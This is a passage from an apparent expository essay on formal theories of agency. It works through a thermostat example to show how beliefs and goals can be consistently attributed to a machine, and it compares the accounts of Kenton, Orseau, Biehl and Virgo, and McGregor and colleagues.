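One example is a thermostat that is on after a reading of "cold" and off after a reading of "warm", and that runs a heater when it is on. In the imaginary problem, the hidden state is whether the room is cold or warm, and the readings are accurate. If a cold room is heated, it has an even chance of being warm at the next step; if not, it stays cold. A warm room has an even chance of staying warm, whether or not it is heated. The reward is 1 for each step the room is warm, minus 0.1 for each step the heater runs, and rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay.

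We interpret "on" as certainty that the room is cold and "off" as certainty that it is warm. The beliefs satisfy the first condition because an accurate reading makes the previous belief irrelevant. For the second, let $V_w$ and $V_c$ be the total expected rewards from a warm and a cold room if the thermostat carries on as it does. Both rooms have an even chance of being warm next, so the totals differ only in the present reward:

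$$V_w - V_c = 1 - (-0.1) = 1.1$$

Heating a cold room lowers the immediate reward by 0.1 but adds $0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.1 = 0.495$ in future rewards, so heating is the better choice. Heating a warm room also lowers the reward by 0.1 but adds nothing later. The thermostat therefore takes the best action in both states, and the interpretation is consistent.

The thermostat's physical workings rule out some interpretations. Suppose that in the imaginary problem the readings are right only 90% of the time, and the room tends to stay as it is whatever the heater does. A second cold reading in a row should then make the thermostat more confident that the room is cold. But the thermostat is in the same state after one cold reading as after two, and that state can't represent both levels of confidence.

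But they don't rule out enough to leave a single answer. We can swap the labels "cold" and "warm" on the hidden states throughout the first problem. The thermostat then believes that the room is warm when it is on, and tries to make the room cold. These beliefs are false of any real room with a heater, but Biehl and Virgo deliberately require only that beliefs be consistent, because an agent can be wrong about its environment. The interpretation therefore depends only on the machine. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps all its beliefs and goals, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test counts the same lack of change as evidence that it isn't an agent.

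Every deterministic machine has a consistent interpretation. We can take the hidden states to be copies of the machine's own internal states, make all inputs equally likely, and set the reward to 1 whenever the machine produces the output it actually produces in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine's beliefs about the hidden state are always correct, and its action is always the best one because the reward is defined to match it. This supports Abel and colleagues' claim that we can describe anything with outputs as if it had a goal. It also shows what a formal reference frame might look like, at least for goals. The observer chooses the imaginary problem and the beliefs, but anyone can check whether they fit a given machine.

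Following Bayes' rule exactly is a demanding standard. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a more general theory that covers some agents with limited reasoning. It attributes to a system states that combine features of beliefs and desires, and shows how these states can update as inputs arrive. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this work using coinduction, a mathematical method for reasoning about processes that never end.

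### Inputs and outputs taken as given

Each of these accounts starts from a division that it doesn't derive:

| Account | What it takes as given | What it then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | a list of variables and the results of experiments on them | which variables are decisions and which are goals |
| Orseau and colleagues | a system's inputs and outputs, with sets of possible agents and devices | how probable it is that the system is an agent |
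| Biehl and Virgo | a machine's states, inputs and outputs, with an imaginary problem | whether the machine solves the problem |
| McGregor and colleagues | a random process with inputs and outputs | which combinations of goals and beliefs fit the process |

Biehl and Virgo note that we may have to define an individual or a boundary before we can pick out a candidate system from a universe with nothing outside it.

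The interpretation can't itself determine which part is the agent, because it has the same symmetry between thermostat and room that Virgo and colleagues accept for good regulators. Suppose the room is so small that one step of heating makes it warm and one step without heating makes it cold. We can then treat the room as the machine, whose input is the heater's setting and whose output is the room's temperature. The thermostat is on after "cold" and off after "warm", and the room is warm after "heat" and cold after "no heat". These are the same machine with different names for its states, so any beliefs and goals we can attribute to the thermostat, we can also attribute to the room.
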